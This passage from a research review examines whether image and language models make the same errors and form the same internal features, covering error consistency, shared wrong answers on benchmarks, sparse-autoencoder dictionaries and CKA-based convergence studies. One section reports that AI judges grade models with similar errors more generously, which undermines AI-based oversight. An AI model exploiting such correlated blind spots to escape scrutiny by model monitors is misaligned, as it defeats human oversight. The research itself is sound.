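| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, flexible | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, restricted | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five image sets, but each held only narrowly on one of them. On the line drawings made of edges, for example, two different architectures scored 0.68, while one architecture trained on two datasets scored 0.10. But changing the data made little difference on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67), and the restricted model did almost as well as the transformer on cue conflict images (0.44 against 0.48). Geirhos and colleagues say that BagNet-9 may be flexible enough to learn a similar rule for those images, or that the hypothesis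 may be wrong.

The first comparison is the stronger evidence, because changing a specific cue in the training data also changed the errors. But differences in accuracy could also explain some of the result. A network trained on stylized pictures is probably more accurate on stylized test images, and the ceiling on κ would then lower its score with the ordinary ResNet-50. BagNet-9 may score low because it is less accurate, since a model that sees only small patches is likely to do badly on silhouettes. Comparing networks with matched accuracies would rule out this explanation.

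Some models trained on very large datasets made errors unlike those of the other models. The clearest case was CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. On sketches, CLIP and a network trained on 940 million images made errors more like people's than standard models did. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was very accurate but its errors matched people's poorly. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 on labels that CLIP had produced for ImageNet hardly changed its behaviour, and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did badly on the altered images. CLIP's advantage seems to have come from a combination of its architecture and its training objective, which counts against the view that the data alone determine which errors a model makes.

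Adversarial examples, images changed slightly to fool one network, often fool others too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that these changes exploit features that predict the label but are brittle and invisible to people. They also argued that different architectures tend to learn similar features of this kind.

### Whether some images are simply hard

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, proposed another explanation for the agreement: most test images are either so easy or so hard that the choice of network hardly matters. They trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, generally changing one thing at a time, such as the random seed, the optimizer, the order of the data or the architecture. Each variant had an error consistency of around 0.7 with the original network. Changing the architecture lowered the score no more than small random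 variations in how graphics chips do arithmetic.

All 13 networks classified the same 48.2% of the 50,000 test images correctly and missed the same 14.3%, so they differed only on the remaining 37.5%. The pattern was similar for 11 very different models, including CLIP and a vision transformer. For 46.0% of the images, at least ten of the 11 were right, and for 11.5%, at least ten were wrong. About 6% of the test images have label errors, but these accounted for only a small part of the images that every network missed.

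A rough calculation shows how much of the score this uneven difficulty could explain. The 13 networks averaged 69% accuracy, so they must have been right on about 56% of the 37.5% of images on which they did not all agree. If their errors on those images were unrelated, two networks would agree on about half of them, or 19% of the whole test. Adding the 62.5% on which all the networks agree gives 81.5%. Chance agreement at 69% accuracy is 57%, so κ would be about 0.57. The measured score was around 0.7, so uneven difficulty could produce most of it, and similarities on the remaining images could account for the rest.

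Meding's team tested the idea by removing the images that all the networks got right or all got wrong. Agreement on the rest was much lower, and in many cases close to zero. This method somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the team chose which images to remove based on the answers of the same networks it was studying. With only two networks, removing every image on which they agreed would leave nothing but disagreements. With 11 or 13 networks the distortion is much smaller, but it still lowers the agreement score.

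A shared shortcut can itself make an image difficult, so difficulty and shortcuts aren't competing explanations. If every network recognizes cows by the grass around them, they will all miss a cow on a beach, whatever their architecture, and the image will count as "impossible". Knowing that all the networks fail on 14.3% of images isn't enough to explain why they fail.

In one of the team's tests, people shown one easy image and one impossible image picked the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time. In a second test, eight people described 100 images of each type. Networks averaged 64% accuracy on images with a clear main object and 37% on those without one, and 61% on images with a normal presentation and 34% on very odd ones. A test that accepts only one label is poorly suited to pictures crowded with objects, so much of the shared failure probably has nothing to do with shortcuts.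 The lower accuracy on oddly presented images is harder to interpret, because a strange setting or viewpoint may remove a familiar cue.

Difficulty also depends on a network's training data. On the line drawings, a ResNet-50 retrained on stylized photographs had an agreement of only 0.10 with the original ResNet-50, lower than that of a different architecture. Retraining should not have had this effect if each drawing were equally difficult for every network. Uneven difficulty explains why agreement is so high on an ordinary test set, but the drop after retraining suggests that training cues help determine which images are difficult.

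Comparing networks' errors with the features they encode is another way to separate the explanations. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on different random samples of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They defined each network's features as the 50 main directions in which its last-layer activations varied. They counted features from two networks as the same if the features' values rose and fell together across the test images.

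Pairs of networks with many features in common always shared many errors. Among pairs with few features in common, some shared few errors and others shared many. Even the lowest overlap was about 35% of the networks' average number of mistakes, which the team describes as far above chance for ten categories. Having many features in common therefore seems to guarantee some shared errors, but isn't necessary for them. The team measured which features the networks encoded, not which ones they relied on.

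### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Error consistency records only whether each model is right or wrong. Language models often take multiple-choice tests, which also show which wrong answer each model chose. These choices are better evidence of whether models make the same mistakes, because two models that fail for unrelated reasons have no particular tendency to choose the same wrong option.

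Kim and colleagues used two public collections of test results. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models in the second collection agreed more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs in the first.

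More accurate models agreed more often, but accuracy wasn't always the strongest factor. In the four-option collection, the team's statistical model predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points. In the larger collection, the same rise in accuracy adds about five points, while a shared developer adds nearly seven and a shared base architecture nearly eight. Company names don't reveal every connection between models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

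The chance rate of one in three holds only if the wrong options are equally tempting, and test writers try to make sure they aren't. Suppose one wrong option attracts three quarters of all wrong answers and the other two attract an eighth each. Two models that err independently would then agree on 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both miss. That is almost exactly the average in the four-option collection, even though the only connection between these hypothetical models is that they are drawn to the same wrong option.

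*ADAGE* (2026), which tests analogical reasoning in several languages, found that when models answered wrongly, they tended to choose the same wrong answer. In Arabic and Japanese, wrong options that closely resembled the right answer attracted more errors than unrelated ones. In Amharic, where the models were close to guessing, the errors spread almost evenly. The gap in errors between close and unrelated options also grew with the models' ability. This suggests that agreement rises with accuracy partly because the few errors strong models still make tend to be on questions with a convincing wrong option, whereas weak models make many scattered guesses.

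Models can also agree because of the test's format. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that differences in overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, and the preference stayed with those letters when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it can't explain agreement among hundreds of models, but it could distort a comparison of a few weak ones.

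A trap option may work through a shortcut. If it attracts models because it repeats words from the question, the models that choose it probably all rely on word overlap. But if it states a popular misconception, they may all have learned the same false claim from the same kind of text, without using a shortcut. The rate of agreement alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Adjusting for accuracy and comparing developers

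Around the same time, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to take account of which wrong answer each model gives. Their measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts differently from one that is 99% sure. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement for a test with *m* options per question is

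c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The final score uses the same formula as κ.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions with complete certainty, and both miss the same 30%. Their error consistency is 1, whichever wrong answers they choose. Under CAPA, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. Their CAPA score is 1 if they always choose the same wrong option, but if they always choose different ones, they agree on only the 70% they get right, and the score drops to (0.70 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.38.

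The team applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that successive versions of one company's model wouldn't inflate the result. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, which means the models in them made more similar errors even after adjusting for accuracy.

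The team also checked whether question difficulty explained the trend. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, did not appear different enough to remove it. However, CAPA calculates expected agreement by assuming that a model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, as the one-in-three baseline does. If stronger models err mainly by choosing wrong options designed to be tempting, their similarity scores would rise for that reason too.

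Shared errors matter when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more similar to good judges and more often right. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model was nevertheless more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

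This bias can arise even if a judge doesn't favor its own style, because a judge that shares a model's wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found this effect in their data. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

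### Evidence from models released in 2026

The closest test on recent models had them judge responses rather than answer questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench test set. Each model chose the reference answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of five smaller open models, which averaged 66% accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

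The researchers converted such correlations into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three leading models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A unanimous vote by three companies' models therefore provides only a little more independent information than one model's opinion. Errors were about as similar between providers as within one. The average similarity was 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

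Each item has only two possible answers, so two judges that are both wrong must have chosen the same response. Tempting wrong options can't inflate the result the way they can in multiple-choice tests. After the team adjusted for how hard each item was for the small models, the average correlation between leading models was almost unchanged on RewardBench (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons.

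Wrong reference answers remain a possible explanation, and they matter more as models improve. Suppose that 4% of the reference answers are wrong and that each judge independently makes mistakes on 4% of items. Each judge would then appear to be about 92% accurate. When a reference answer was wrong, nearly all the judges would disagree with it, and this would be counted as a shared error. The correlation would be about 0.46, even though the judges shared real mistakes only by coincidence. With 5% wrong references and 3% independent mistakes, it would be about 0.59.

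Hossain and colleagues checked for label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran that check on the small open models, which make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels have little effect. Adjusting for difficulty wouldn't necessarily help either, since weak judges can't reliably identify a wrong reference answer. On the safety comparisons, the three leading models agreed with the reference only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Either the models share some large mistakes about safety, or they share a view of it that differs from that of the people who wrote the labels. The team leaves the cause open. A useful next step would be for experts to re-examine every item on which all three models disagreed with the reference.

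*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions and found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some of their confident errors. It lists shared biases from pretraining, common misconceptions and faulty questions as possible causes.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, controlled more directly for tempting wrong options. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, asking each question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly wrong answers to each question cluster on one option, and counted only agreement beyond that level. After this adjustment, agreement generally remained above chance.

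Their correction assumes that each model's errors fall on questions at random, so two models that fail on the same hard questions still appear unusually similar. It also makes nearly universal shortcuts harder to find. If all 38 models relied on the same misleading cue, then when any two were compared, the other 36 would cluster on the same wrong answer, and the correction would subtract the agreement that a study of convergence is meant to detect.

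Tieman and Markou also found that models that write alike tend to fail together somewhat more often. They measured similarity in writing by how well a compression program could use one model's responses to shorten another's, after correcting for the mix of characters in the text. Average excess agreement was 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 in the least similar fifth. Similarity in meaning showed no such pattern. The writing samples came from open-ended prompts unrelated to the test questions, so the two measures didn't draw on the same responses.

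Models also share errors on questions without answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so averaging the answers of 30 such models would reduce error only about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than across families. Extreme quantities inflated some of the correlations, but the average errors of different models still had a correlation of at least 0.60 after several corrections for this.

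Some language models do make different mistakes from the rest. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that classify political texts. Many of them mislabelled the same documents, but RoBERTa made a different set of errors. RoBERTa is an older kind of transformer that reads a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next word, and users normally train it on labelled examples of the task. Like CLIP among the image models, it differs from the others in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains its errors.

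### Recognising a shortcut from the errors it causes

An overall agreement score is a poor way to detect shared shortcuts, because a shortcut is usually right on ordinary test data and so causes few errors. Suppose two cow detectors both rely on grass and are tested on 1,000 ordinary photographs, ten of which show cows on beaches. Both miss those ten cows, and each makes 40 other errors, unrelated to the other's. They share about 12 of their 50 errors, which gives a κ of only 0.19. Two detectors with no common cue could easily score higher if both failed on 30 blurred pictures.

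The evidence is stronger when the test sets a suspected cue against the correct answer and records each model's answer. Cue conflict images do this for texture. If a network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, the error is evidence that it used texture. With 16 categories, a random wrong answer would match the texture only one time in 15, so two networks that repeatedly give the texture's category are very probably both using texture. If one of them gives the cat's category instead, the two don't rely on texture to the same degree. Blurred or mislabelled images can't produce this pattern, because they don't push errors towards one particular answer.

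In the 2021 image study, models that differed in their reliance on a cue still made similar mistakes. Adversarially trained networks classified cue conflict images by shape more often than nearly all the other models did, so they relied less on texture. Yet their errors on sketches clustered with those of the standard networks. Sketches contain little of an object's normal texture, so errors on them are weak evidence of how much a network relies on texture.

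*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tests language models on questions in which an obvious detail suggests the wrong answer. In the title question, a short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get to the car wash too. Among 12 models, the five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker open models. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. This seems to contradict the finding that better models make more similar errors.

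The measure may account for some of the difference. It divides the number of questions that both models fail by the number that at least one of them fails. If a strong model fails ten questions and a weak model fails those ten and 50 others, the score is only 10/60, or 0.17, even though the weak model fails every question that the strong model fails. To find out whether the strong model doesn't use the shortcut or only uses it less often, a researcher would need to change the misleading detail in the ten questions it fails and see whether its answers change.

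## Whether different models form the same internal features

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's errors which cue misled it, so they also compare the features that models compute internally. Universality is the claim that different networks trained on similar data form the same internal features. A network can't rely on grass as a cue unless it encodes grass in some form. If universality holds, these networks all have the features needed for the same shortcuts, although some may not use them.

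### Matching units between networks

Each layer of a network is made of units, and each unit outputs a number when it detects a particular pattern. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared the units of four image networks. All four had nearly the same design as AlexNet, were trained on ImageNet, and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

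The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so unit 12 in one network has no reason to correspond to unit 12 in another. The team therefore matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of the other whose activity correlated with it most closely over a large set of images. Matches were closest in the first layer, where the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3, and poorest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. The team concluded that the networks share a core of features, but each also learns some rarer ones that the other lacks.

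The team also gave every unit its own partner, which left some units with a much worse match. They suggested that networks may use different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, the sixth unit gets an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks represent faces equally well.

A small example shows how two networks can hold the same information without sharing a single unit. Suppose three units in one network measure three uncorrelated properties of an image, *a*, *b* and *c*, which vary equally. Three units in another network compute these mixtures:

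(2a + 2b − c)/3,  (−a + 2b + 2c)/3,  (2a − b + 2c)/3

The three mixtures determine *a*, *b* and *c* exactly, but no unit in the second network correlates above 0.67 with any unit in the first. The two sets of units span the same subspace along different directions. Li and colleagues found signs of this in their networks, where groups of units matched better than single units did.

### Sparse autoencoders

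Single units are also hard to compare because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers who study language models now often use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activations of the model under study. It turns a list of activations *h* into a longer list of feature strengths *z*, and then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

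Here σ sets negative values to zero and, in some versions, keeps only the few largest values. Training adjusts the weights (W) and offsets (b) to make the rebuilt activations ĥ as close as possible to *h*, while keeping most of *z* at zero. The result is a dictionary of features, often tens of thousands, with only a few active at a time. Each feature has a direction in the model's activation space, given by its column of W_dec. Researchers or a language model label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

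A dictionary depends on two training runs, the language model's and the autoencoder's. If two models' dictionaries differ, the difference could come from the language models or from the autoencoders.

### Evidence that language models share features

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared feature dictionaries from pairs of language models. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose features shared none of the words that activated them most, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

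They then tested whether the paired features were arranged alike in the two models, using SVCCA, a score that finds directions in two spaces that line up after rotation and averages their correlations. Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two Google models of different sizes, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter comparison, based on the distances between features, gave 0.195, still far above its random baseline of 0.0004. The match varied by subject. In two small Pythia models, features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

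These scores are limited evidence about universality because the filtering keeps pairs that already have some words in common and discards most of the rest. The method also works only with models that split text into the same tokens (words or pieces of words). The main comparisons were therefore between closely related models, such as two sizes of Gemma or two versions of Llama, rather than between models from different developers.

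*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) removed the second limit by training one dictionary for four language models from different families, Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which translate its activations into the common features and back. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, only slightly less than the 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Of each model's 128 strongest features for the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four models. The strength of a typical shared feature had a correlation of about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times as high as with separate dictionaries matched afterwards.

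Some of this agreement comes from the training method, which rewards features that can rebuild the activations of all four models. To address this, the team froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only their encoders and decoders. The frozen dictionary fitted Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer, as well as a dictionary trained for that model alone. This is good evidence that the models hold corresponding information, but weaker evidence that they would divide it into the same features on their own, since a trained encoder can recombine a model's directions to fit the dictionary.

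Ognev and colleagues also scored each shared feature on how strongly it affects a model's output. These scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, so two models can recognise the same concept in the same passages and use it differently.

### One model, many dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) eliminated differences between models by training pairs of autoencoders on the same language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They then matched features one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular).

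The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, a larger model with larger dictionaries. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Autoencoders with an older design gave more repeatable results, but the researchers still advise treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

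The number of matching features also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. With one autoencoder design, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% to 29% as the data increased. The autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the 500-million-token one, so good reconstruction does not mean that an autoencoder has found repeatable features.

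The most detailed account of the unmatched features comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

| Language model (the same in both runs) | What differed between autoencoders | Features that matched |
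|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Seed | 75% on average |
| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | Seed | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | Seed | 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B (Ghosh and colleagues) | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B (Ghosh and colleagues) | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% |

The matching rule for GPT-2 was looser because it used only the decoder directions and let several features match the same one. The rows also differ in dictionary size and autoencoder design, so they can't be used to rank the models. In every row, the language model stayed the same, so every mismatch must come from the autoencoder. If dictionaries from two different models share only 30% of their features, that alone isn't evidence that the models differ.

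Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together covered much the same subspace in every run, as in the example of the three mixtures. They think the autoencoders were dividing up a shared region in different ways. Stable features also had more effect on GPT-2's predictions. Deleting unstable features barely changed those predictions, even when the team deleted four times as many to allow for how rarely they are active.

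Unstable features could still matter for shortcuts despite that result. They tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, and shortcuts in text often rely on such cues. The deletion test averaged over ordinary text, so a cue that appears in one passage in a thousand would have little effect on the average, though it could still determine the model's answer in those passages. A search limited to features that recur in every dictionary might miss such a cue, even if every model relied on it.

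### Comparing whole representations

Another approach avoids matching features and compares the overall pattern of activations in two models. The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same *n* inputs through both models and record the activations in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

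CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two models arrange the inputs identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated. The models can have different numbers of units, and nobody has to decide which unit corresponds to which.

CKA depends heavily on the choice of inputs, which matters for shortcuts. The table compares three pairs of models on photographs from the earlier example, first using only the cow on a pasture and the empty street, then using all four by adding the cow on a beach and the empty meadow. Grass and cow shape again each have a value of +1 or −1.

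| First model encodes | Second model encodes | CKA, pasture and street | CKA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and shape | Grass and shape | 1 | 1 |
| Grass only | Shape only | 1 | 0 |
| Grass (tripled) and shape | Grass and shape (tripled) | 1 | 0.22 |

Grass and shape always go together in the pasture and street photographs, so on those two CKA gives a perfect score to two models with no feature in common. Ordinary test sets come close to this situation whenever a shortcut is strong. Adding the beach and meadow photographs exposes the difference. A low score can also mislead, since both models in the last row encode both features and differ only in how strongly. The models in the first row are the earlier Models A and B, which get a perfect score on all four photographs even though they give opposite answers on two of them.

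Nearest-neighbor overlap asks a simpler question. For each input *i*, researchers find the *k* inputs with the most similar activations in each model, and then calculate what share of these neighbors the two models have in common:

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If six of a photograph's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models, that photograph scores 0.6. With k = 10 neighbors and n = 1,024 inputs, unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1), or roughly 0.01. The score depends only on which inputs are nearest, not on their exact distances. It has the same weakness as CKA, because two models that both group grassy scenes together score high whether or not they use grass to answer.

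### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different objectives and handle different kinds of data. As evidence, they compared vision models with language models on pictures and their captions. The more capable the models were, the more a picture's neighbors in the vision model overlapped with its caption's neighbors in the language model.

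Models may keep some shortcuts as they approach this common picture of reality, because a statistical model of the world would include the fact that cows usually stand on grass. Convergence of this kind could spread that shortcut to every capable model. It should be less likely to spread cues peculiar to one dataset, such as a photographer's signature, which other models' training data would lack.

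Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Larger models have more units per layer, and when there are many units and few inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated activations. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model this way gives 288 chances of a lucky match, and comparing a 40-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 960.

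To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the inputs of one model so that its pictures no longer belonged to the other's captions, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They took a high percentile of the scores, *c*, as the new zero point:

calibrated score = (score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if the score is below c

After calibration, CKA and similar scores mostly stopped rising with model size, but nearest-neighbor overlap still rose. The team concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

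Two replies followed in the autumn of 2026. In one, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) noted that nearest-neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, they added a measure that is global but ignores distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links, and then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration. The trend weakened, both locally and globally, when they required the distances to agree.

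In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) disputed both results. They found that about 88% of the links shared by two spanning trees join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one. They also objected that the calibration's zero point depends on the layer pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real match. For CKA, this chance score grows with the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary, and in some model families it rises faster with model size than the CKA score itself.

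Calibration can reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a zero point of 0.20, while a large model has a raw score of 0.60 and a zero point of 0.45. The small model's calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38, and the large model's is 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27.

Shi and colleagues found that in LLaMA-1, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 before calibration to −0.85 after it. The trend disappeared in BLOOMZ and shrank in OpenLLaMA, but survived in Pythia. When the team used Huh and colleagues' data preparation and compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. With a different method of scaling the activations, however, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ reversed for both CKA and neighbor overlap. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results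 also rest on only three model sizes each, so the data neither establish global convergence nor rule it out.

Neighbor overlap also depends on the size of the test. For pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap among ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from roughly twice the chance level to 14 times that level. The low raw overlap suggests that the models have little in common, but the comparison with chance suggests that their agreement is far from accidental.

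### Similar activations and different answers

Most of these studies don't examine what the models do with their representations. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, commonsense and common misconceptions. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, just before it began to answer. The main results come from the 91 pairs formed by 14 of the models. The other two, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were used to check the effect of scale.

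Usama and Chang found that models' internal representations were more alike on problems few of the models solved than on problems most of them solved. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models converge because they represent the world correctly. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Neighbor overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 against 0.584), as did CKA with the two largest models included (0.901 against 0.839).

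In mathematics, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so the models that succeed must work in similar ways. They say they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs a separate test. In the other subjects, CKA was higher on hard problems, by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and a negligible 0.007 in commonsense. The four differences average about 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all the problems together, so part of the overall gap may reflect a different mix of subjects among the hard and easy problems.

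The researchers propose that the general pattern arises from attention, the process transformers use to weight each earlier word. In the six models they examined, attention was spread more evenly on harder problems. A model that can't find the relevant words may take in a rough average of the whole question, and such averages would look similar in any model. So far this is only a correlation, because nobody has changed the attention pattern to see whether similarity follows.

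Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. Usama and Chang infer that models represent a question in similar ways but compute their answers differently. If so, models could encode a cue similarly but differ in whether it affects their answers. But the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

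Another reason for caution is that the models were more alike before training. Their average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, and neighbor overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Hermann and Lampinen saw something similar in image networks, which became less alike when they learned texture. Much of the similarity between language models must therefore come from the transformer design. The CKA and overlap scores also lack the correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues recommend, and chance similarity could be high with only 800 problems and thousands of units per layer.

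The last test came closest to measuring reliance. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the signal common to both models was weak. They then deleted the directions that the probe used and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, or about one out of at most 70. On the larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed, ranging from 3% to 7% in the eight models tested.

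Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. Their numbers fit this conclusion, but the feature they studied is unusual. A signal that a question is easy may predict success without helping a model choose an answer. Deleting a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a word repeated from the question, could have a much larger effect. The experiment shows that many models can share a feature that matters little to any of them, but not how often this is true of shortcuts.

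### Testing for shared reliance

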